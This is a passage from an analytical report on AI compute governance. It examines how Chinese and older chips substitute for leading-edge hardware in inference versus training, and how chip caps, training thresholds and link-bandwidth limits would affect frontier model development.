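At DeepSeek, inference therefore came first, then post-training by others, then a plan for pretraining. It is uncertain whether V4 fits this order. Cunningham (2026) notes in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* that Reuters reported some use of Ascend chips in training V4, but Huawei didn't say at which stage.

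### How many Ascend chips replace one NVIDIA chip

In a leaked talk with investors in July 2026, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly said that the company had about 16,000 Huawei accelerators, equivalent to about 4,000 of NVIDIA's B-series chips. Cunningham modeled this ratio and found that it depends on the workload.

| Measure | Ascend chips needed to match one GB300 |
|---|---|
| Memory capacity and bandwidth | About 2 |
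| Arithmetic | About 5 |
| Inference | 3–5 |
| Frontier training | 8–10 |

This is the clearest estimate for real chips, and it supports the claim that weaker hardware substitutes better for inference than for training, but the links between chips explain only part of the difference. For the Ascend 950DT, the inference ratio is about 3, and the chip's slower arithmetic alone would raise the training ratio to 5. Communication delays, failures and recovery time must account for the remaining factor of 1.6 to 2. These figures are modeled, and nobody has published a measurement of the same training run on both kinds of chip.

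### Large models pretrained on Chinese chips

The strongest counter-evidence comes from Meituan, a Chinese delivery and local services company that released LongCat-2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, in June 2026. According to The Standard's *China's Meituan says new AI model trained on domestic chips*, the company trained the model from scratch on 50,000 Chinese chips. Trivium China's *Meituan trains trillion-parameter model on domestic chips* (2026) calls it the largest model trained entirely on such chips.

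Meituan didn't name the chips. XYZ Labs' *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs* says outsiders inferred from technical clues that they were Ascend 910Cs. Cunningham thinks the older 910B or a similar chip is more likely, because Meituan said its chips had less memory than an H800.

Cunningham estimates that the run used about 10²⁵ FLOP, three times as much as DeepSeek-V3, and could have taken about 33 days. Memory was the main bottleneck. Meituan divided the work in six ways and grouped the machines into pods of up to 48, with fast links inside each pod. It says this layout raised throughput by about 30 percent and that the run never had to go back to an earlier saved state.

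LongCat-2.0 shows that weaker chips can pretrain a very large model if the developer has enough of them and connects them well, but not that they can pretrain a frontier model. The run used about a fiftieth of the estimated compute of Grok 4, which came out a year earlier, and Cunningham reports that the model scores below the leading ones on independent benchmarks. Meituan also hasn't published how efficiently the chips worked.

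Earlier models trained on Chinese chips were smaller. Blablová and Rahman name iFLYTEK's Spark 3.5, from January 2024, as the first language model reportedly trained entirely on Chinese hardware. Training on Chinese chips began well before DeepSeek moved most of its inference to them, so DeepSeek's order of inference before training doesn't hold for every company.

Cunningham also estimates that pretraining a model like Moonshot's Kimi K3, at about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would take 27,000 Ascend 950DTs about 90 days, or 81,000 of them about 30 days. Both come to 2.4 million chip-days, so the estimate assumes that tripling the number of chips cuts the time to a third. The thesis is that this assumption fails for large enough runs on weak hardware. Because the estimate relies on the assumption, it can't show whether the ratio for training rises with the size of the run.

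### Other reasons for the same order

The Ascend 910C's listed specifications are not especially weak. In Blablová and Rahman's table, it has 76 percent of the H100's arithmetic speed, nearly the same memory bandwidth and 60 percent more memory. The table lists its links at 540 GB per second, faster than those of the H800s DeepSeek had already used to train V3. The clusters DeepSeek tried may have had slower links than listed, but if they didn't, link bandwidth alone can't explain why training failed.

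Software is a likely cause. NVIDIA's CUDA programming system is twelve years older than CANN, which developers describe as unstable and poorly documented. These problems affected inference too. In DeepSeek's tests, the 910C reached only about 60 percent of the H100's inference performance, less than its arithmetic speed or memory bandwidth would suggest. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) describes the Ascend version of a popular inference program as a separate codebase with only some of the original's features. Poor software probably affects training more, because training adds the backward pass, the optimizer and constant synchronization, which all need reliable code.

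Unreliable chips would also delay training more than inference. Chips in a training run have to stay synchronized, so one faulty chip holds up the whole run, as a slow link does. This partly supports the view that weaker hardware substitutes better for inference than for training.

A shortage of Chinese chips can lead companies to use them for inference before training, even if the chips handle both equally well. A company can begin inference with a few hundred chips and add more as they arrive, but a large pretraining run needs thousands at once. Memory has been a particular constraint on chip supply. The Decoder cites a SemiAnalysis projection that China's main memory maker would supply enough high-bandwidth memory in 2026 for only 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs.

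Huawei's release schedule alone would have led developers to move inference to its chips before training. TrendForce reports that Huawei launched the Ascend 950PR, designed for inference, in early 2026 and planned to release the 950DT, designed for training, at the end of the year.

Political pressure had the opposite effect in DeepSeek's case. It led the company to try training on Ascend before the chips and software were ready, which made a failure more likely. Without that pressure, DeepSeek might have trained on NVIDIA chips because it preferred them, with no failed run to report.

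Cunningham points out that China also has large numbers of chips from makers such as Cambricon, which shipped an estimated 142,000 in 2025. Developers can't easily combine different makers' chips in one training run, because their software, communication systems and number formats differ. But each maker's chips can run separate inference jobs or experiments. Even if every chip worked perfectly, a mix of chips would still be harder to use for training than for inference.

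### What happens to older chips

Older NVIDIA chips make a cleaner comparison because they run much the same software as new ones and have a long record of reliability. Somala estimates that arithmetic speed has tripled every two years, while memory bandwidth and capacity have grown 1.6-fold over the same period. At those rates, a four-year-old chip would have a ninth of a new chip's arithmetic speed but about 40% of its memory bandwidth.

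Actual chips differ in the same direction, but by less. The B200 has about 7 times the A100's arithmetic speed, 3.8 times its memory bandwidth and 3 times its link speed. The A100 is therefore furthest behind in arithmetic, which matters more for training and prefill than for decode. Somala adds that GPUs typically use about 10 percent of their arithmetic capacity when generating tokens, compared with 30 to 50 percent in training.

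This gives operators a reason to move ageing chips from training to inference, and Somala expects China's stock of A100s, A800s and H800s to stay useful for inference. But this argument rests on specifications and typical workloads. Benchmarks of whole systems show a wider gap for very large models, where it takes about 15 H100s to replace one GPU in a new rack at ordinary chat speeds.

According to Blablová and Rahman, ByteDance and Tencent said they planned to use Huawei chips for inference and keep their NVIDIA chips for training. These plans involve new Huawei chips rather than old NVIDIA ones, but they also give training priority when the best chips are scarce.

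## Does a cap limit the creation of capabilities or only their use?

When the best chips were scarce, Chinese companies tended to keep them for training and serve users on weaker ones. A worldwide cap on leading-edge chips might push other developers to do the same. The case that such a cap would hold back new capabilities more than the use of existing ones rests on four premises:

1. New frontier capabilities come from large training runs.
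2. Uncapped hardware can't host those runs at a tolerable cost.
3. Inference can move to uncapped hardware.
4. Inference does not itself create capability.

If all four claims are true, a cap limits the creation of capabilities while deployment continues. The claims about hardware are better supported than the claims about where progress comes from.

### Where new capabilities come from

Compute for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 (Epoch AI's 90 percent confidence interval is fourfold to sixfold). Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* describes this growth, and the growth of all compute used for AI research and development, as a crucial ingredient of better AI.

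Developers also get more out of the same compute every year. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the training compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. The transformer architecture behind today's language models cut it by a factor of about seven on its own.

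Growth in compute and improvements in algorithms multiply, so together they amount to a factor of about 15 a year. A cap that froze the largest runs at their present size would slow progress but not stop it if algorithms kept improving. If they improved threefold a year, a year under the cap would bring as much progress as about five months without it. If they improved 60-fold a year, the highest estimate Barnett cites, a year under the cap would bring as much as almost nine months without it.

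The slowdown could be larger, because finding better algorithms also takes compute. Epoch AI found that final training runs made up only a small share of R&D compute at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Frontier companies spend heavily on experiments to learn which ideas work at scale, and a cap would make those experiments more expensive too. The premise is therefore more accurate if it covers large experiments as well as final runs. Small experiments can run on weaker hardware, so they would continue.

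### Whether uncapped chips can host a frontier run

Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) point out in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that low-communication training doesn't reduce the compute a run needs, and that the largest companies can adopt any improvement themselves. Both points weaken the obvious argument that low-communication training could let uncapped hardware host frontier runs.

In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, Epoch AI researcher Ege Erdil calls frontier training across ordinary computers almost impossible because the internet is too slow and unreliable. Decentralized runs since then have been small, which supports his view.

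However, uncapped hardware could be much better than gaming cards on home connections. If the cap is set above the H100, factories can keep making H100s with fast links. At 40 percent of peak speed, 100,000 H100s would perform about 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, two thirds of the estimate for Grok 4's training. Only 2.3 H100s are needed to match the arithmetic speed of one B200, and a rich company could probably tolerate using that many more chips.

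The premise that weaker hardware substitutes better for inference than for frontier training is therefore strong for gaming cards and scattered servers. It is weaker for Huawei's chips, an estimated eight to ten of which are needed to match one GB300, and probably false for recent data-center chips, at least at the scale of today's training runs. A cap that excludes recent data-center chips would raise the cost of frontier training but would not prevent it.

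### How much inference can move

Most inference can run on weaker chips, but it costs more, from two or three times as much for bulk work to about ten times as much for ordinary chat with a very large model. The fastest services can't run on them at all.

Software is a smaller obstacle for a well-funded developer. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic has built a system that assigns its workloads to chips from Amazon, Google, NVIDIA and AMD. Anthropic told investors that this took years of significant investment. All of these suppliers make leading-edge chips, but similar software could assign less urgent work to weaker chips.

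The supply of uncapped chips is the harder problem. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The remaining factor of about 1.8 came from getting more inference out of each unit of computing capacity. If much of that gain came from the newest hardware, a cap would slow further gains. Existing services could then continue on uncapped chips, but they might not grow or get cheaper as fast as they do now.

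### Inference that creates capability

The claim that inference doesn't create capability is the weakest of the four. Rollouts are inference, and so is most of what an AI system does when it carries out research. Developers also have commercial reasons to use inference this way. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the company's prospectus as a plan to have AI improve its successors, and thinks Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't do this. This is a commentator's interpretation of a document for investors, so it is evidence of what the company intends but doesn't show what inference can achieve.

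A defender of the premise can reply that most of these routes still depend on strong hardware. Rollouts improve a model only when a trainer uses them to update its weights. Distillation needs a capable teacher model, and some new ideas can be tested only in large experiments. Extra computation during inference needs no training, but it helps only with tasks the model can already sometimes solve.

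This reply shows that inference needs some capped hardware alongside it, but the amount may be small. If rollouts occupy 80 percent of the chips in a reinforcement learning job, a developer who moves them all to uncapped chips can run five such jobs with the capped chips that one job needed before. A cap would therefore hold back pretraining much more than reinforcement learning, so the strength of the argument's conclusion depends on how much future progress comes from pretraining.

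### The chips that serving leaves behind

Moving inference to uncapped chips also frees the capped chips that used to serve users, so they can be used for training. This displacement works against the cap.

Suppose a developer has 100 capped chips and uses 40 to train models and 60 to serve users. If it moves all the serving to uncapped chips, it can train on all 100, 2.5 times as many as before. Training compute at the frontier grows about fivefold a year, so an increase of that size would normally take about seven months. It would take about eight months if compute grew fourfold a year, or six months if it grew sixfold.

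The developer gains this only once, because it then has no serving left to move. But the seven-month figure is based on the growth rate before the cap. If the cap slowed the growth of training compute to 1.5-fold a year, a 2.5-fold gain would equal more than two years of growth. Displacement could therefore weaken a new cap considerably in its first years.

If uncapped chips are plentiful, a threefold inference penalty doesn't reduce the gain, because the developer can use 180 of them to replace the 60 capped chips running inference. If it can get only 90, it can move 30 capped chips to training, which grows from 40 chips to 70. The gain is smaller for ordinary chat with a very large model. Replacing one GPU in a new rack then takes about 15 H100s, so 90 H100s would free only six GPUs.

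In general, let *T* be the number of capped chips in training and *S* the number serving users. Let *U* be the number of uncapped chips available and *r* the substitution ratio for the inference in question. Training then grows by a factor of

1 + min(*S*, *U*/*r*)/*T*.

### How laboratories divide their compute

The 40/60 split in this example is an assumption. The latest estimate in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) is that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and research and development, which includes training. The research share was higher in 2024.

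According to press reports used by Epoch AI, Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training its models in 2025. Its revenue and gross margin imply another $2.7 billion on inference, so about 60 percent of the total went to research and development.

| Case | Growth in training or research compute | Equivalent at fivefold growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed split, all serving moves | 2.5 times | 7 months |
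| Assumed split, 90 uncapped chips, 3 needed per capped chip | 1.75 times | 4 months |
| Assumed split, 90 uncapped chips, 15 needed per capped chip | 1.15 times | 1 month |
| OpenAI's split in 2025, all serving moves | 2 times | 5 months |
| Anthropic's split in 2025, all serving moves | 1.7 times | 4 months |

With real splits, displacement is worth somewhat less than in the example. The Anthropic figure is less certain because it divides spending rather than chips. Both splits date from 2025, and the serving share may have risen since.

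A single training run could, however, grow by more than these figures. Suppose that of 50 chips in research and development, 10 work on the final run and 40 on experiments. Adding 50 displaced chips to the final run would make it six times as large, which is worth about 13 months. But the developer could already have made the run five times as large by giving up its experiments. If it chose not to, it probably values the experiments more than a larger run, and would divide the displaced chips between the two.

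Developers could also take capped chips from other users. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The five best-resourced frontier developers together probably used less than half.

If those five held the 100 chips in the example, everyone else would hold at least another 100. Moving all of the others' work to uncapped chips as well would let training grow at least fivefold, or by a full year's growth. That is an extreme case, since much of that work may need capped chips too, but it suggests that larger runs could also use chips from outside frontier developers' own serving.

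### When serving outbids training

Displacement assumes that developers want to use the displaced chips for training. Scarcity could have the opposite effect, because a chip serving customers earns money at once, while a chip used for training pays off later or not at all. Forlini reports that Anthropic had revenue of $11.6 billion and compute costs of $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026. With demand for tokens exceeding supply, a company might move chips from training to serving. If serving rose from 60 to 80 of the 100 capped chips, training would fall from 40 chips to 20.

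Research's share of OpenAI's compute fell between 2024 and 2025, but the amount of compute it used still grew. Epoch AI estimates that the company's total compute rose from the equivalent of 386,000 H100s at the end of 2024 to 1.74 million a year later. Even half of the later total is more than twice the entire earlier total. A cap would remove most of that growth, so a similar shift in shares could reduce the amount of compute used for training.

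Uncapped chips limit how much companies will pay to serve users on capped ones. For ordinary chat, H100s become competitive once a GB300 costs nearly ten times its current price. Above that price, companies should start moving chat to H100s, provided H100s remain available at their present price. Bulk work would move at a much lower GB300 price. Frontier training has no comparable alternative, so developers might keep paying for capped chips, particularly if they expect to lose customers to any rival with a better model.

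There is no evidence from a worldwide cap on whether training or inference would get priority on the capped chips. In either case, cheap inference on uncapped chips leaves more of the capped ones for training. This increases training compute if developers put training first, and limits its loss if customer demand would otherwise divert chips to inference.

### Why training is easier to restrain than inference

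In August 2026, Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that governments should act before anyone trains a dangerous model, because training is easier to monitor than use. A frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs to train, but one small cluster can run it afterwards. A government has to watch a limited number of large clusters to prevent training, but it would have to watch every cluster that could run the model to prevent its use.

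Destroying the model isn't a reliable alternative. The weights of the largest open models take up about 1 TB, so they are easy to copy, and ordinary training leaves copies on many chips and in many saved checkpoints. Even a developer that deleted every copy might be unable to prove it to a rival government. Barnett therefore recommends preventing the training of such models while allowing inference on existing ones. This would also make restraint cheaper and more acceptable to the public.

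Serving a frontier model on a few GPUs is inefficient compared with using dozens or hundreds. That matters to a company with millions of customers, but much less to someone who wants a single copy for an attack. Automated research is an intermediate case, because it may take many copies working for a long time. Barnett accepts that dangerous uses that need a lot of inference may be possible only on large clusters, which governments could already be monitoring.

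Because inference is easy to run on weaker hardware, useful services can keep running under a chip cap, but so could a dangerous model. A cap can delay such a model, but it does little once somebody has trained one and the weights have spread.

### The thresholds of Scher and colleagues

Scher and colleagues, who work at the same institute as Barnett, propose an agreement led by the United States and China that limits training runs directly. The agreement would track new AI chips from the factory onwards and halt production where tracking isn't possible.

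| What the rule covers | Threshold | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Any training run | 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned above this level |
| Further training of models that predate the agreement | 10²³ FLOP | Banned above this level |
| Any training run | 10²² FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring above this level |
| A cluster of AI chips | The arithmetic speed or memory of 16 H100s | Must be in a monitored facility above this level |

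DeepSeek-V3's pretraining took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the agreement would ban repeating it. Training Covenant-72B, at 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, would need approval. People could still run both models.

The cluster limit follows from the other limits. At half their peak 8-bit speed, 16 H100s take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP, the level that needs approval, and two years to reach 10²⁴, the level that is banned. A small group could therefore reach the approval level but would have great difficulty reaching the banned one.

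The memory test matters most for weaker hardware. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 GB of memory, the same as 40 RTX 5090s, so the test sets the limit at 40 of these gaming cards. Arithmetic speed alone would allow 75. For H20s, the memory test lowers the limit from about 107 chips to 13.

Limiting unmonitored clusters to that much memory also separates inference from training quite well. Such a cluster could hold DeepSeek-V3's weights at one byte each, about 671 GB, with room for conversations, but not the model's full training state, which takes up more than 10,000 GB. It could hold the training state of a model with at most 80 billion parameters.

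Low-communication training weakens this protection. Eight clusters of the permitted size could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about three months. Even if training with eight replicas took 1.5 times the compute, they would need less than five months. The agreement forbids this because it treats chips that work together over a network as one cluster, but enforcing that rule requires someone to detect that the clusters are working together.

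Small clusters are hard to find. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) write in *How to Catch a GPU* that satellites reliably detect facilities above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100s, while sixteen H100s draw only about 11 kilowatts. They expect that as thresholds drop, finding hidden chips will fail before the agreement's other two tasks, controlling monitored chips and tracking new ones. Their analysis excludes consumer GPUs, so it doesn't show how an agreement could deal with much of the hardware that a cap would exempt.

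Better algorithms would require lower thresholds. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling by a factor of three each year, the safe limit would fall from 16 H100s to less than one after three years, which is equivalent to about three RTX 5090s. Scher and colleagues conclude that the agreement also has to restrict research on AI algorithms. They say this is normally a bad idea but see no alternative, because they doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers or should try.

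### Limiting how many chips can be linked

Another approach is to allow powerful chips but prevent buyers from connecting too many of them. Under a "fixed set" rule, each chip would exchange data at full speed only with other chips in an authorized group, called a pod. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a version that came out of a request for comment by the US Bureau of Industry and Security. It would keep traffic between a chip and others outside its pod below 1 GB per second.

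Of the eight proposed agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, five limit the bandwidth or delay of links, while only two cap chip production. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) include both in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, but they use arithmetic as the main trigger for their controls because they consider measures such as link bandwidth too complex and variable for that purpose.

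Ansari rates link limits built into the chips as speculative, the lowest of four readiness levels, and notes that no chip has them yet. No one had published an analysis of which limit would stop frontier training but allow other uses.

A rough calculation suggests that a limit of 1 GB per second is too high to prevent large training runs, assuming that it applies to each chip separately. In the earlier example of a dense model on 100,000 H100s, with each replica spread over 64 chips, every chip had to send about 7 GB per second, so ordinary training would take at least seven times as long under the limit. But if the replicas exchanged updates only every ten steps, each chip would need to send just 0.7 GB per second. With more than 1,500 replicas, Epoch AI's extrapolation implies that training this way would take about four times the compute to reach the same quality.

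Smaller pods would obstruct training more, but developers could connect them with pipeline parallelism. Ten pods of eight B200s have enough memory for DeepSeek-V3's training state. At 40 percent of peak speed, a pod in the middle of the pipeline would send its neighbors about 9 GB per second of activations and gradients. That slightly exceeds the 8 GB per second the rule would allow a pod, but sending 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers would halve the traffic. The pods would also have to exchange weight updates with other replicas, but low-communication methods can keep this traffic small.

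A much lower limit might work better. At the speed of a home connection, about 7.5 million bytes per second, the pipeline would run more than 100 times too slowly without compression. A pod could still serve users at that speed, because text needs little bandwidth. Serving some very large models on pods of only eight chips would cost more than on a rack, up to about four times as much in the benchmarks described earlier.

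Low-communication methods mainly reduce traffic between replicas and have much less effect on traffic within them. Kryś and colleagues therefore suggest that export controls focus more on the networking inside servers and on the bandwidth and latency of chips' memory. Such controls would restrict training more than a limit on links outside the server, but they would also restrict inference, because decode needs memory bandwidth most.

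### Three designs for a cap

A cap's effect depends on which chips it counts. The simplest design limits only the production of new leading-edge chips. A variant exempts chips with limited links to other chips, no matter how fast they are otherwise. A third design limits the total computing capacity of all AI chips, including weaker ones.

| Design | Pretraining | Reinforcement learning | Deployment |
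|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on new leading-edge chips only | Can continue on existing chips, but growth slows | Rollouts move to uncapped chips, while trainers compete for capped ones | Continues at higher cost, with the fastest services hit hardest |
| Cap that exempts chips with limited links | Continues on exempt chips unless the link limit is very strict | Rollouts are free to grow, and trainers may fit in one pod or a few | Grows almost freely if pods are large |
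| Cap on total compute | Has to compete with every other use | Rollouts use up the same limited capacity as everything else | Grows only through better efficiency or at the expense of training |

A cap on new leading-edge chips fits the four-premise argument best, but it would take time to work because developers could keep training on the chips they already have. At 40 percent of peak speed, the compute OpenAI had at the end of 2025 could perform about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, 12 times the estimate for Grok 4. A run that size would require OpenAI to stop everything else and connect all its sites, but even a quarter of its chips could support a run three times the size of Grok 4's. Displacement would then add to the training compute available under the cap.

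Exempting chips with limited links would help deployment most. Manufacturers could give these chips the fastest arithmetic and memory available, so they would run inference and reinforcement learning rollouts with little penalty. But only the link limit would restrain training. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s despite their slower links, which suggests that such a limit may not be enough. The exemption would also leave training largely unrestrained if reinforcement learning turns out to matter more than pretraining. Transformer raises the same concern about monitoring, since reinforcement learning needs less networking and might not need such conspicuous facilities.

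Under a cap on total compute, serving can't move to uncapped chips because there are none. Such a cap also removes the asymmetry between training and serving that makes a cap attractive, since every token served uses capacity that could have gone into training. Because the cap leaves the division between the two to the market, developers could still carry out very large training runs by outbidding other users. A government that wanted to limit training in particular would also need a limit on each run.

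Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) gives example limits of 10²⁷ FLOP for training and 10²⁰ FLOP per second for inference. The inference limit is about the peak speed of 100,000 H100s. A fine-tuned model's training total includes the computation that prepared its data, which seems to cover rollouts, and a distilled model's total includes the training of its teacher. Counting this way would make it harder to create capabilities through work that looks like inference, but inspectors would need reliable records of where a model's training data came from, and these would be hardest to get from scattered, uncapped chips.
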